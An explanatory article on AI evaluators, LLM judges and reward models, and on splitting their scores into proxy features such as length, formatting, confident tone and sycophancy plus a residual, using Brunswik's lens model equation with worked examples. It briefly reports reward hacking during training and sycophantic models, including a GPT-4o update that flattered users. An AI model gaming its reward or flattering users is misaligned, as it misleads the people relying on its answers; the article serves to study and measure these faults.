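# Splitting AI Evaluators' Scores into Visible Proxy Features and a Residual

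## AI evaluators and the features their scores may follow

An AI evaluator is a language model that grades the output of other language models. Developers use AI evaluators because paying people to read and compare answers is slow and expensive, and because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. One main kind, the LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) given grading instructions in a prompt. The other, the reward model, is a language model that developers have trained further on records of which answers people preferred, so that it outputs a single number for each answer. Both kinds give scores that partly follow visible features of an answer, such as its length. A regression can split a score into the part those features predict and a remainder, but it is harder than it seems to tell which part tracks the answer's real quality.

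The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to a question or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. A third variant adds a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Lambert (2025) reprints their pairwise prompt in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In that prompt, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to consider depth and level of detail but to ignore the length of the responses, which even a human grader might find hard to do.

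People use the scores mainly to rank models, select answers and train models. On leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge compares answers from different models, and each model's share of wins determines its rank. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In training, the evaluator scores the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

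### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The raw material is a set of pairs. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The developer then takes an existing language model and attaches a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number, the score $r$. To get from two scores to a preference, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

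$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. For each pair in the data, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

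Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the loss, since the two answers in a pair always respond to the same prompt. So a score of 3 on one question and 2 on another need not mean that the first answer is better.

It takes very little for a feature like length to get into the score. Imagine a reward model so crude that it has a single weight, $w$, which it adds to the score of the longer answer in every pair. If annotators chose the longer answer in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average loss is

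$$-p\log\sigma(w) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-w)$$

and the loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = p$, which means $w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.5$ the weight is zero. At $p = 0.6$ it is 0.41, and from then on the model scores the longer of any two answers 0.41 higher, whatever is in it.

Real preference data can favor longer answers and list-style formatting. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite earlier work in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

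The calculation gives a weight of 0.41 regardless of why annotators chose the longer answer. The longer answers may have been more complete, or an annotator may have mistaken length for helpfulness or rewarded confidence in a wrong answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

A reward model receives the whole text as input, so it could in principle learn to score the content and ignore the length. How far it does so depends on its ability to reason and on the answer pairs used to train it. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a Bradley-Terry model that cannot reason through a mathematics problem has trouble learning "answer correctness" and relies instead on the amount of detail in the solution. If every rejected answer in the training data is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse differences in format but little about subtle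 factual errors.

### The main proxy features

A proxy feature is a property of an answer that someone can name and measure, and it may or may not correlate with quality. Psychologists who study human judgement call such properties cues. Their lens model, which describes how people use cues to make judgements, also applies to AI evaluators.

Length is the easiest feature to measure. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a model asked about the benefits of exercise might reply, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." Their padded version names the same three benefits but mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol, and takes 41 words instead of ten. Longer answers do not always score higher. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several recent reward models score correct answers lower when they are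 long. The developers of those models had curated the training data to counter a preference for verbosity.

Scores may also follow the use of lists and bold text. An answer can present the same three benefits in a sentence or in three bullet points with the key words in bold. A researcher can find this markup with simple pattern matching and count it across a hundred thousand answers in minutes.

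A confident tone is a matter of phrasing. Fein and colleagues compare "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. Confidence is a good sign only if the writer has grounds for it, and a reader cannot tell that from the wording alone.

Agreement with the user and flattery are often both called sycophancy, but they are measured separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as going along with a user's false claim when the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question. For example, a model might agree with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but answer "Canberra" when asked what the capital is. Flattery is praise aimed at the user, such as "You are fantastic", and can appear in a correct answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most of it exaggerates the quality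 of what the user has contributed. Both features are harder to count than words or bullet points, because a person or, often, another LLM has to read the answer and label it.

### Splitting a score

Suppose a user asks two models what a 50-euro jacket costs after a shop takes 20% off and then another 10% off the reduced price. One model answers correctly in ten words: "40 euros after the first discount, 36 after the second." The other writes 210 words under a heading, explains how discounts work, wrongly adds 20% and 10% to make 30%, and gives the answer as 35 euros in bold.

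Suppose an LLM judge gives a short answer 6 out of 10 and a long one 7. Suppose also that a researcher has fitted a straight line to the judge's scores for thousands of other answers, with word count as the only feature. The line starts at 5 and rises by 0.01 for each word. (All these numbers are invented.) The proxy part of a score is what the line predicts for an answer of that length. The residual is the actual score minus that prediction.

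| | Short and right | Long and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 210 |
| Judge's score | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Proxy part | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Residual | +0.9 | −0.1 |

The judge scored the wrong answer higher, and the proxy part of the score is also higher for that answer. The residual is higher for the right answer, because the judge gave the short answer more than it usually gives ten-word answers and the long answer slightly less than it usually gives 210-word answers. An example like this doesn't establish that the proxy part is bias and the residual is quality, or that subtracting the proxy part would make a better evaluator.

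The same numbers in the table could come from a different question, such as what to check before buying a used car. The short answer is "Check the mileage. Low mileage means the car is fine." The long one covers service history, rust, accident records and a test drive. The judge again gives them 6 and 7. This time the judge's score and the proxy part both rank the better answer first, and the residual favours the bad one. The judge may have given the short answer 0.9 points more than its length predicts because of its confident tone, a proxy feature that was not on the researcher's list.

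The split is calculated from scores and features alone, without information about which answer was better, so it can't show that the proxy part is bias or that the residual is sound judgment. The proxy part can reflect real quality when the feature goes with quality, as length does when a question calls for a thorough answer. The residual is everything in the score that the fitted line leaves out. Some of it may come from the judge's grasp of the content, and the rest can come from unlisted features or noise. For instance, Fein and colleagues found reward models that score answers up or down according to how closely they resemble the writing style of particular language models. If word count were the only listed feature, most of that effect would stay in the residual.

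Benchmark designers deliberately build cases where style favors the right answer and cases where it favors the wrong one. Wang and colleagues describe RM-Bench, a test for reward models in which each right and each wrong answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine combinations. The right answer has the richer style in three of them, the wrong answer does in another three, and the styles match in the rest. A reward model that follows style will do well on the first group and badly on the second. Because the designers balanced the groups, RM-Bench can't be used to measure how often style and correctness go together in ordinary use, which determines whether the proxy part of the score is worth keeping.

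Leaderboards already adjust for length and formatting. Compar:IA, a French government arena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, and it applies this adjustment, called "style control", by default. Its voters are people, not AI evaluators, but the statistical problem is the same. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) report that on one day in July 2026 the adjustment raised GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. They offer two explanations for such shifts. Presentation may sway voters regardless of content, in which case the adjustment removes a bias, or stronger models may write clearer, better-structured answers, in which case it removes part of what made them better. They could not determine from their data how much each contributes, and they recommend publishing both rankings.

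### Quality by which measure?

To find out which part of a score tracks quality, a researcher must compare the scores with an outside measure of quality, called a criterion. Three criteria are common.

Verifiable correctness is the clearest standard of answer quality. If a jacket's correct price is 36 euros, an answer can be checked against that figure, and a program can be run against its tests. But this standard covers only questions with a checkable answer, and it doesn't measure whether the explanation is easy to follow. Expert ratings can also cover fields like medicine, law or counselling, but they take up experts' time, and experts disagree. Ordinary users' preferences are the most plentiful, and reward models usually learn from something close to them.

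User votes and correctness checks can disagree about the same answers. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a large public site where users compare two anonymous models. They had two LLMs check the answers to mathematics questions and kept the 2,143 cases where the checkers agreed. In 23% of these, only one answer was right, and users picked it 74% of the time. The mistakes users noticed included errors in sums with discounts and taxes. When both answers were right, users still declared a winner 56% of the time, so something other than correctness decided those votes.

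Suppose an AI evaluator's scores partly follow how much bold text an answer contains. In the Compar:IA votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for which model wrote it and for its other formatting. Favouring bold will therefore make the evaluator agree better with users' votes, and a researcher who uses those votes as the criterion will find that the proxy part of the scores has predictive value. The same part might be worthless if the criterion were an answer key.

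Even so, users' preferences do not justify everything an evaluator favours. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose between formatted and plain versions of 30 answers, to test whether LLM judges' preference for formatting matched what readers want. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version more often than the readers did. With two readers and 30 pairs, the sizes of the gaps are rough, but the gap for the most extreme judge was too large to attribute to chance.

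Experts and ordinary users can also disagree about how an answer affects its reader. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once by default, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend's replies endorsed the poster's account of what happened and who was to blame more often than the default replies did, and the therapist's replies less often. Lay raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified, and they rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. Agreement with the user would therefore look harmless if lay ratings were the criterion, but a clinician who worries that it entrenches a distressed person's reading of events would count it as a fault.

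OpenAI ran into a version of this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

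## The lens model equation applied to an AI evaluator

A researcher who has a criterion can work out how well each part of a score tracks it. This takes two regressions on the same features, one for the scores and one for the criterion. The method comes from psychology, where researchers have used it since the 1950s to compare people's judgements with the facts.

### From Brunswik's lens to an equation

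The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) mainly studied perception. People can't directly perceive how far away a hill is, so they infer it from cues, such as how large the hill looks and how clear its outline is. These cues can mislead. In fog, for example, a nearby hill looks faint and can seem farther away. Brunswik thought every cue to a hidden state of the world was fallible in this way, so people learn to rely on several at once.

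He drew this as a lens. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues trace the image to his colleague Fritz Heider. The hidden state is on the left, the judgement on the right, and the cues in a column between them. Lines fan out from the hidden state to the cues and meet again at the judgement, like rays of light passing through a lens. The lines on the left represent how closely each cue is related to the hidden state, and those on the right represent how much the judge relies on it. For an AI evaluator, the hidden state is the quality of an answer, the cues are its proxy features, and the judgement is the score.

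Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, was the first to use the model outside perception. His 1955 study used data from ten clinical psychologists who estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The patients' scores on an ordinary IQ test served as the criterion. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that the median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the test scores was 0.47.

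Hammond then took four factors from the inkblot test and fitted one regression to the patients' IQ scores and another to each psychologist's estimates. The four factors together had a correlation of 0.479 with IQ, so the typical psychologist did about as well as the best formula that used only those four. To see how well a regression could reproduce a psychologist's judgements, Hammond fitted it on 39 of the patients and used it to predict the psychologist's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predictions and estimates was 0.85. The regressions also showed that some psychologists relied on factors unrelated to IQ, while others neglected factors that were related to it.

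In 1964 Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published an equation that linked the two regressions to the accuracy of the judgements. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), the editor of *Psychological Review* had sent their manuscript to the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker for review. Tucker published a simpler version the same year. Researchers now generally use his version, known as the lens model equation.

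### Deriving the equation

Take a set of answers, each with an evaluator's score $Y_s$ and a criterion value $Y_e$, such as an expert's grade. (In the psychological literature, $s$ stands for the subject who judges and $e$ for the environment.) Rescale both so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which leaves their correlation unchanged. Then regress each of them on the same list of features:

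$$Y_s = \hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s, \qquad Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + \varepsilon_e$$

Here $\hat{Y}_s$ is the proxy part of the score and $\varepsilon_s$ is its residual. For quality, $\hat{Y}_e$ is the part that the features predict and $\varepsilon_e$ is the rest.

The validity of the whole score is its correlation with the criterion, which psychologists call achievement and write as $r_a$. For two variables with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation equals the covariance, and the covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances:

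$$r_a = \text{Cov}(\hat{Y}_s, \hat{Y}_e) + \text{Cov}(\hat{Y}_s, \varepsilon_e) + \text{Cov}(\varepsilon_s, \hat{Y}_e) + \text{Cov}(\varepsilon_s, \varepsilon_e)$$

The two middle terms are zero. A least-squares regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with each of its features. If the residual still rose with word count, for example, a steeper line would have fitted better. Since $\hat{Y}_s$ is a weighted sum of the features, $\varepsilon_e$ is uncorrelated with it too, and the same goes for $\varepsilon_s$ and $\hat{Y}_e$. This step works only if both regressions use the same features and the same answers.

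A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The features account for a share $R_s^2$ of the variance of the scores, so $\hat{Y}_s$ has a standard deviation of $R_s$ and $\varepsilon_s$ has one of $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. On the criterion's side the standard deviations are $R_e$ and $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. Write $G$ for the correlation between the two predictions and $C$ for the correlation between the two residuals, and the remaining terms become

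$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

The lens model equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of scores and any criterion, whatever process produced them. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the judge works by adding up weighted cues. Hammond at first thought that clinicians did something very close to this, but he later admitted he had overemphasised regression as a model of how people combine information. Likewise, a regression on word count may describe an LLM judge's scores well even if nothing inside the model corresponds to a weight on word count.

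The validity of each part follows quickly. The proxy part is uncorrelated with $\varepsilon_e$, so its covariance with the criterion is just the first term, $G R_e R_s$. Dividing by its own standard deviation, $R_s$, gives its correlation with the criterion. The same division works for the residual:

$$\text{validity of the proxy part} = G R_e, \qquad \text{validity of the residual} = C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

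*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) uses the product $G R_e$ to estimate what would happen if a regression fitted to a person's judgements replaced that person.

If word count is the only feature, both predictions are straight-line functions of word count, so $G$ can only be 1 or −1. With several features, $G$ is high when the evaluator weights them in roughly the same proportions as the criterion does. It can also be high when the weights differ, if the features are correlated. For example, if longer answers contain more points, an evaluator that follows word count will make nearly the same predictions as an examiner who counts the points in an answer.

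$C$ is above zero when the evaluator and the criterion share something that the regressions missed. That could be a real understanding of the content, but Karelaia and Hogarth note that $C$ can also differ from zero because the researcher left out a variable or because the relation to a cue isn't linear. For example, if an examiner and an LLM judge both favor answers that cite sources, and citations aren't among the listed cues, the judge's residual will correlate with that examiner's grades simply because of this shared preference.

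Hammond and his colleagues first applied the equation to an earlier study in which clinicians with three levels of training had predicted the IQ of 30 patients from ten inkblot cues. Dhami and Mumpower report that the groups had similar values of $R_s$ and $C$, but the better-trained groups had a higher $G$. The groups' judgments were about equally predictable from the cues, but the better-trained clinicians weighted the cues more in line with how well each one predicted IQ.

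### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has several thousand answers to school mathematics problems, each with an examiner's grade and an LLM judge's score. She counts the words and the equations in every answer, and the two counts happen to be uncorrelated. The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with word count and none with the number of equations. The examiner's grades have a correlation of 0.20 with word count and 0.35 with the number of equations. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

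Squared correlations add when features are uncorrelated, so $R_s$ is 0.80 and $R_e$ is $\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.35^2}$, or 0.40. The prediction of the judge's scores uses word count alone, while the prediction of the grades uses both counts, and the correlation between the two predictions is $G = 0.20/0.40 = 0.50$. Suppose also that $C$ is 0.35. When the judge scores an answer higher than its counts predict, the examiner tends to as well, perhaps because both have followed the algebra and found it correct.

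The proxy part holds $0.80^2$, or 64%, of the variance of the scores, and its validity is $0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.20$. The residual holds the other 36%, and its validity is $0.35 \times \sqrt{1-0.40^2} = 0.32$. For the whole score, the equation gives

$$r_a = 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.32 = 0.35$$

Discarding the proxy part would lower the validity from 0.35 to 0.32, even though the residual is the more valid of the two parts. This is because longer answers are slightly better in this example, and the residual contains no information about length.

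The trouble with this judge is that it gives length too much weight. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, the best weighted combination of them has a validity of $\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.32^2} = 0.38$. To reach it, the researcher leaves the residual alone and multiplies the proxy part by

$$\frac{G R_e}{C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}} \times \frac{\sqrt{1-R_s^2}}{R_s}$$

which comes to 0.47 here. She should therefore remove about half of the effect of length. The multiplier is zero only when $G R_e$ is zero, so removing the proxy part completely is the best choice only if that part has no validity at all.

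These differences in validity have little effect on how often two answers are ranked in the examiner's order. If scores and grades jointly follow a normal distribution, a judge with a validity of 0.35 ranks a random pair of answers in that order 61% of the time. The residual alone does so 60% of the time, and the best combination does so 62% of the time.

In a variant of this example, the examiner's grades have a correlation of 0.40 with the number of equations and none with word count, while the judge still follows word count. $R_s$ and $R_e$ don't change, but $G$ is 0 because the judge's scores and the grades correlate with different features. The proxy part therefore has no validity. The residual alone still has a validity of 0.32, but the whole score has a validity of only $0.60 \times 0.32 = 0.19$. Removing the proxy part would now raise the share of pairs in the right order from 56%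 to 60%.

The table adds two more values of $G$ and keeps $R_s$ at 0.80, $R_e$ at 0.40 and $C$ at 0.35 throughout.

| $G$ | Validity of proxy part | Validity of residual | Validity of whole score | Best reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The judge's own weighting is close to the best possible when $G$ is 0.90. When $G$ is −0.50, the judge gives higher scores to long answers although they tend to be worse, and this nearly cancels out the residual's contribution. The best reweighting in that case penalises length.

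### When the residual beats the whole score

The residual alone is more valid than the whole score when $C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ is greater than $r_a$. Substituting the lens model equation for $r_a$ and rearranging gives the general condition:

$$G R_e R_s < C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\left(1-\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\right)$$

If the residual has some positive validity, this is easier to read as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{validity of proxy part}}{\text{validity of residual}} < \frac{1-\sqrt{1-R_s^2}}{R_s}$$

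At an $R_s$ of 0.80, the right-hand side is 0.50, so removing the proxy part helps if that part is less than half as valid as the residual. In the first example, removal did harm because the ratio was 0.62. The break-even point would have been a $G$ of about 0.40. The threshold rises with $R_s$, from 0.27 at an $R_s$ of 0.50 to 0.72 at 0.95. When the listed features dominate the scores, they are worth keeping in full only if they are fairly good guides to quality.

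The proxy part alone is more valid than the whole score if the ratio of the residual's validity to the proxy part's is below $\sqrt{(1-R_s)/(1+R_s)}$. At an $R_s$ of 0.80, that threshold is one third. At the same $R_s$, the whole score is more valid than either part alone if the proxy part is between half and three times as valid as the residual.

Dhami and Mumpower describe $R_e$ as an upper limit on a judge's accuracy, which is true only if $C$ is zero. In Hammond's data, the psychologists' median correlation with IQ rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when they also had a record of what the patients had said during the inkblot test, well above the 0.479 that was possible from the four factors alone. Assuming the factors predicted IQ equally well for these patients, a psychologist at the median must have had a residual with a validity of at least 0.42, because $\sqrt{0.479^2 + 0.42^2}$ is 0.64. The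 psychologists had learned something from the patients' words that the four factors didn't capture.

Karelaia and Hogarth found higher values of $C$ in studies where people had to identify the cues themselves than in studies where the experimenter supplied them. An AI evaluator is in a similar position to the people who had to identify the cues, since it reads the whole answer and the researcher's list includes only a few of the answer's features.

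### Why $R_s$ alone can't show which part is valid

$R_s$ is the easiest of these quantities to obtain because it requires only the scores and a program that counts features. A researcher who finds an $R_s$ of 0.80 might report that 64% of the variance in a judge's scores is due to superficial features, and readers may well take this to mean that the scores are 64% bias.

But all four judges in the table have an $R_s$ of 0.80, and the validity of their whole scores ranges from 0.03 to 0.48. $R_s$ appears in neither of the two formulas for validity and determines only how much each part counts in the whole score.

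A low $R_s$ is equally ambiguous. Karelaia and Hogarth call $R_s$ "response consistency", or how steadily a person applies a rule. That name fits a laboratory task where the person sees only three numbers, because departures from the rule are then mostly slips. But an LLM judge could give an answer the same score on every reading and still have a low $R_s$, because it responds to content that isn't on the list of features.

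Lending decisions by LLMs are a real example of high predictability with almost no validity. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave five LLMs the details of 600 loan applicants from a German credit dataset. The records classed half the applicants as good risks and half as bad. The models were judging people rather than grading answers, but the analysis has the same form. Weller and Barkett fitted one regression to each model's decisions and one to the recorded classifications, using the same 20 cues, such as the loan's duration and the applicant's employment.

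The models' decisions were very easy to predict. Given a random applicant whom a model accepted and a random one whom it rejected, the regression gave the accepted one the higher probability of acceptance 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Yet the models' decisions matched the records in only 44% to 54% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. The cues allowed better accuracy, since a regression on them matched the records 71.5% of the time, but the models weighted them differently. Weller and Barkett compared the two sets of weights using cosine similarity, which is closely related to $G$ and is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from −0.25 to 0.06.

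They ran the same analysis on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial, this time with ten LLMs. The cosine similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and it correlated at 0.85 with accuracy across models and prompts. Here, the similarity of the weights largely played the role of $G$ in the equation.

A higher match is only as desirable as the criterion. In the credit data, the historical decisions gave some weight to an applicant's sex, marital status and foreign-worker status, and a model with a $G$ of 1 would have copied that weighting.

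The criterion in AI evaluation can have a similar problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how well models that read only the surface form of the answers could reproduce five public sets of labels used to check LLM judges. The models reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' study of LLM judges. Guessing between two answers would match about half, so $R_e$ is above zero for these labels. As with bold text in the Compar:IA votes, a proxy part that follows form can be valid by this criterion whether or not form is related to quality.

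### Looking behind a low validity

When a person judges badly, a psychologist can only infer from the judgements which cues the person used. With an open-weight language model, a researcher can also record the internal states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses these recordings to split the judge's side of the lens into two steps. The model first encodes the cues of a text in its internal states and then turns those states into an answer, and a useful cue can be lost at either step.

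Laubrock asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. He also fitted probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal states. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. The internal states therefore contained the information, but the models either did not use it in their answers or used it backwards.

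This makes the last row of the table more plausible. In a pilot with commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked AI-written chat messages as less likely to be AI-written than human ones with all five prompts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages, and they recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own, respectively. Laubrock did not compute $G$ or $C$, so we can't tell which term of the equation produced the reversed ranking.

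His training experiment shows a separate risk in the choice of texts. He added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training data. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to mistake AI writing for human writing and vice versa. Apparently, the features that indicate AI writing in a newspaper indicate human writing in a chat.

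In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) argued that psychologists should stop varying one factor at a time under artificial conditions and should sample situations from the population they want to draw conclusions about. This applies to AI evaluators because $R_e$, $G$ and $C$ all depend on how features relate to quality in the answers under study. An evaluator's proxy part may have a validity of 0.20 on homework problems and −0.20 on medical questions, even if the evaluator stays the same.

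### Without a criterion

Often there is nothing to check the scores against. Another of Hammond's students, Herring, asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, but had no objective measure of the response. Hammond could still fit a regression to each clinician's judgements and compare the regressions of a medic and a psychologist. According to Dhami and Mumpower, this one-sided use of the lens became the most common. Their example is a study of 81 British judges who made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical cases, for which no outcome, such as whether the defendant absconded, could be observed.

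Without the criterion, a researcher can still use the regression to learn which cues the judge follows and how strongly. Repeating cases can also show whether the judge decides the same way again, as the bail study did with seven cases. But the researcher cannot calculate $R_e$, $G$, $C$ or $r_a$, which all involve the criterion. For any given $R_s$, the scores and features allow the validities of the two parts to be any pair of numbers whose squares add up to no more than 1.

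A second AI evaluator's scores can replace the criterion in the lens model equation, but the equation then breaks down the two evaluators' agreement rather than their accuracy. A high $C$ could mean that both evaluators understand the answers, or that both favour the same unlisted feature. Expert ratings are a better substitute, and Hammond used them in some later studies, though the result then depends on how good the experts' ratings are.

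Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that replacing a person's judgements with the fitted part of a regression would improve them slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He recommended doing so "blindly" where the criterion is missing or vague. This means keeping the proxy part and discarding the residual, which is the opposite of subtracting the effect of length from an evaluator's scores.

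Each policy depends on an assumption about $C$ and $G$. Camerer's is justified if the residual is mostly human inconsistency, so that $C$ is close to zero. The developer's is justified if the listed features are poor guides to quality, so that $G R_e$ is close to zero or negative. Camerer could draw on many studies in which psychologists measured people's judgements against a criterion. His rule doesn't automatically apply to AI evaluators, because their residuals may contain much more than inconsistency.

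## Choices that change the size of the residual

The residual is the part of the scores that a particular regression doesn't explain, so its size depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the evaluator. Two researchers studying the same evaluator can get different values of $R_s$ because they listed different features, fitted different curves or scored each answer a different number of times.

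### Which features are on the list

In the used-car example, the judge gave the short answer 0.9 points more than its length predicted, perhaps because of its confident tone. Suppose the researcher adds confident wording to the regression, and the new formula gives confident answers 0.8 extra points but is otherwise the same. The residual falls to 0.1, although the judge hasn't changed. The residual includes the judge's preference for any feature left out of the regression, except the part captured by correlated features that are included.

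Public leaderboards have adjusted for more proxy features over time. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* adjusted the rankings on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) for length and markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Before that, voters' preference for emojis affected the adjusted ranking as if it were substance, except where emoji use correlated with length or markdown. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time, which isn't visible in the answer's text.

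A list can also be too long to count as superficial. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used up to 6,000 words and two-word phrases from summaries, and up to 6,000 more from the source documents, to predict which summaries are hard for LLM judges but easy for people. In the jacket example, such a list could include "36 euros". If a judge recognises the right price, some of its credit for correctness would then move from the residual to the proxy part. Some researchers have an LLM propose the features, as in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026).

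*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines the split for reward models the same way the lens model does. It points out that the feature weights depend jointly on the reward model, the feature list and the set of answers, so they can change when the answers do, for example after a model has trained against the scores.

### Curves and overfitting

Suppose a judge gives its highest scores to answers of about 200 words and marks shorter and longer answers down equally. If the word counts in the sample are spread evenly around 200, the best straight line is flat and $R_s$ is zero. The judge's whole response to length is then in the residual, where it could be mistaken for a response to content. Fitting a curve instead would move it into the proxy part. The same can happen with combinations of features, for example when a judge rewards lists in long answers but not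 in short ones.

A very flexible model, or a long list of features, can fit accidents of the sample. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), for example, uses five features of regulatory texts, such as reading difficulty and the number of cross-references, to predict how sensitive LLM compliance checkers are to the rule they are given. The regression explains 48% of the variance, but it has only 19 data points. With so few, five features unrelated to the outcome would explain 5/18, or 28%, on average. The usual correction for this lowers the 48% to 29%, and the regression as a whole isn't statistically significant.

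With thousands of word features, researchers need a more direct check. They fit the model on some of the answers and measure how well it predicts the scores of the others, as Hammond did with the second half of his patients. For AI evaluators it's safer to hold out whole prompts, because answers to the same question share vocabulary. Otherwise the model could learn that answers about mortgages score low and seem to predict well when tested on more of them.

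Sometimes a simpler model does better on new cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, then used 100 essays with human scores to convert the judges' scores to the human scale, and tested the conversions on 400 others. The typical error was 191 points without any conversion, 160 after adding a constant and 154 after fitting a straight line. A more flexible method, which matched the two sets of scores percentile by percentile, had an error of 178. These conversions related scores to other scores rather than to features, but a feature regression can overfit in the same way. Its residual is then too small on the sample, because the proxy part has fitted some of the judge's noise and some of its response to content.

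### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Most uses of a reward model compare answers to the same prompt, but a regression that pools answers to many prompts can be misleading about those comparisons. In an invented example, an easy question has answers of 50 and 150 words that score 7 and 8, and a hard question has answers of 350 and 450 words that score 4 and 5. On each question, the answer that is 100 words longer scores one point higher. But a line fitted to all four answers falls by 0.8 points per 100 words, because the hard question has longer answers and lower scores. Subtracting this line to remove the effect of length increases the longer answer's lead on each question from 1 point to 1.8.

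The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the features before fitting the line. For a reward model, this also removes the constant for each prompt, which training leaves arbitrary. Lamparth and colleagues show that the weights then don't depend on these constants.

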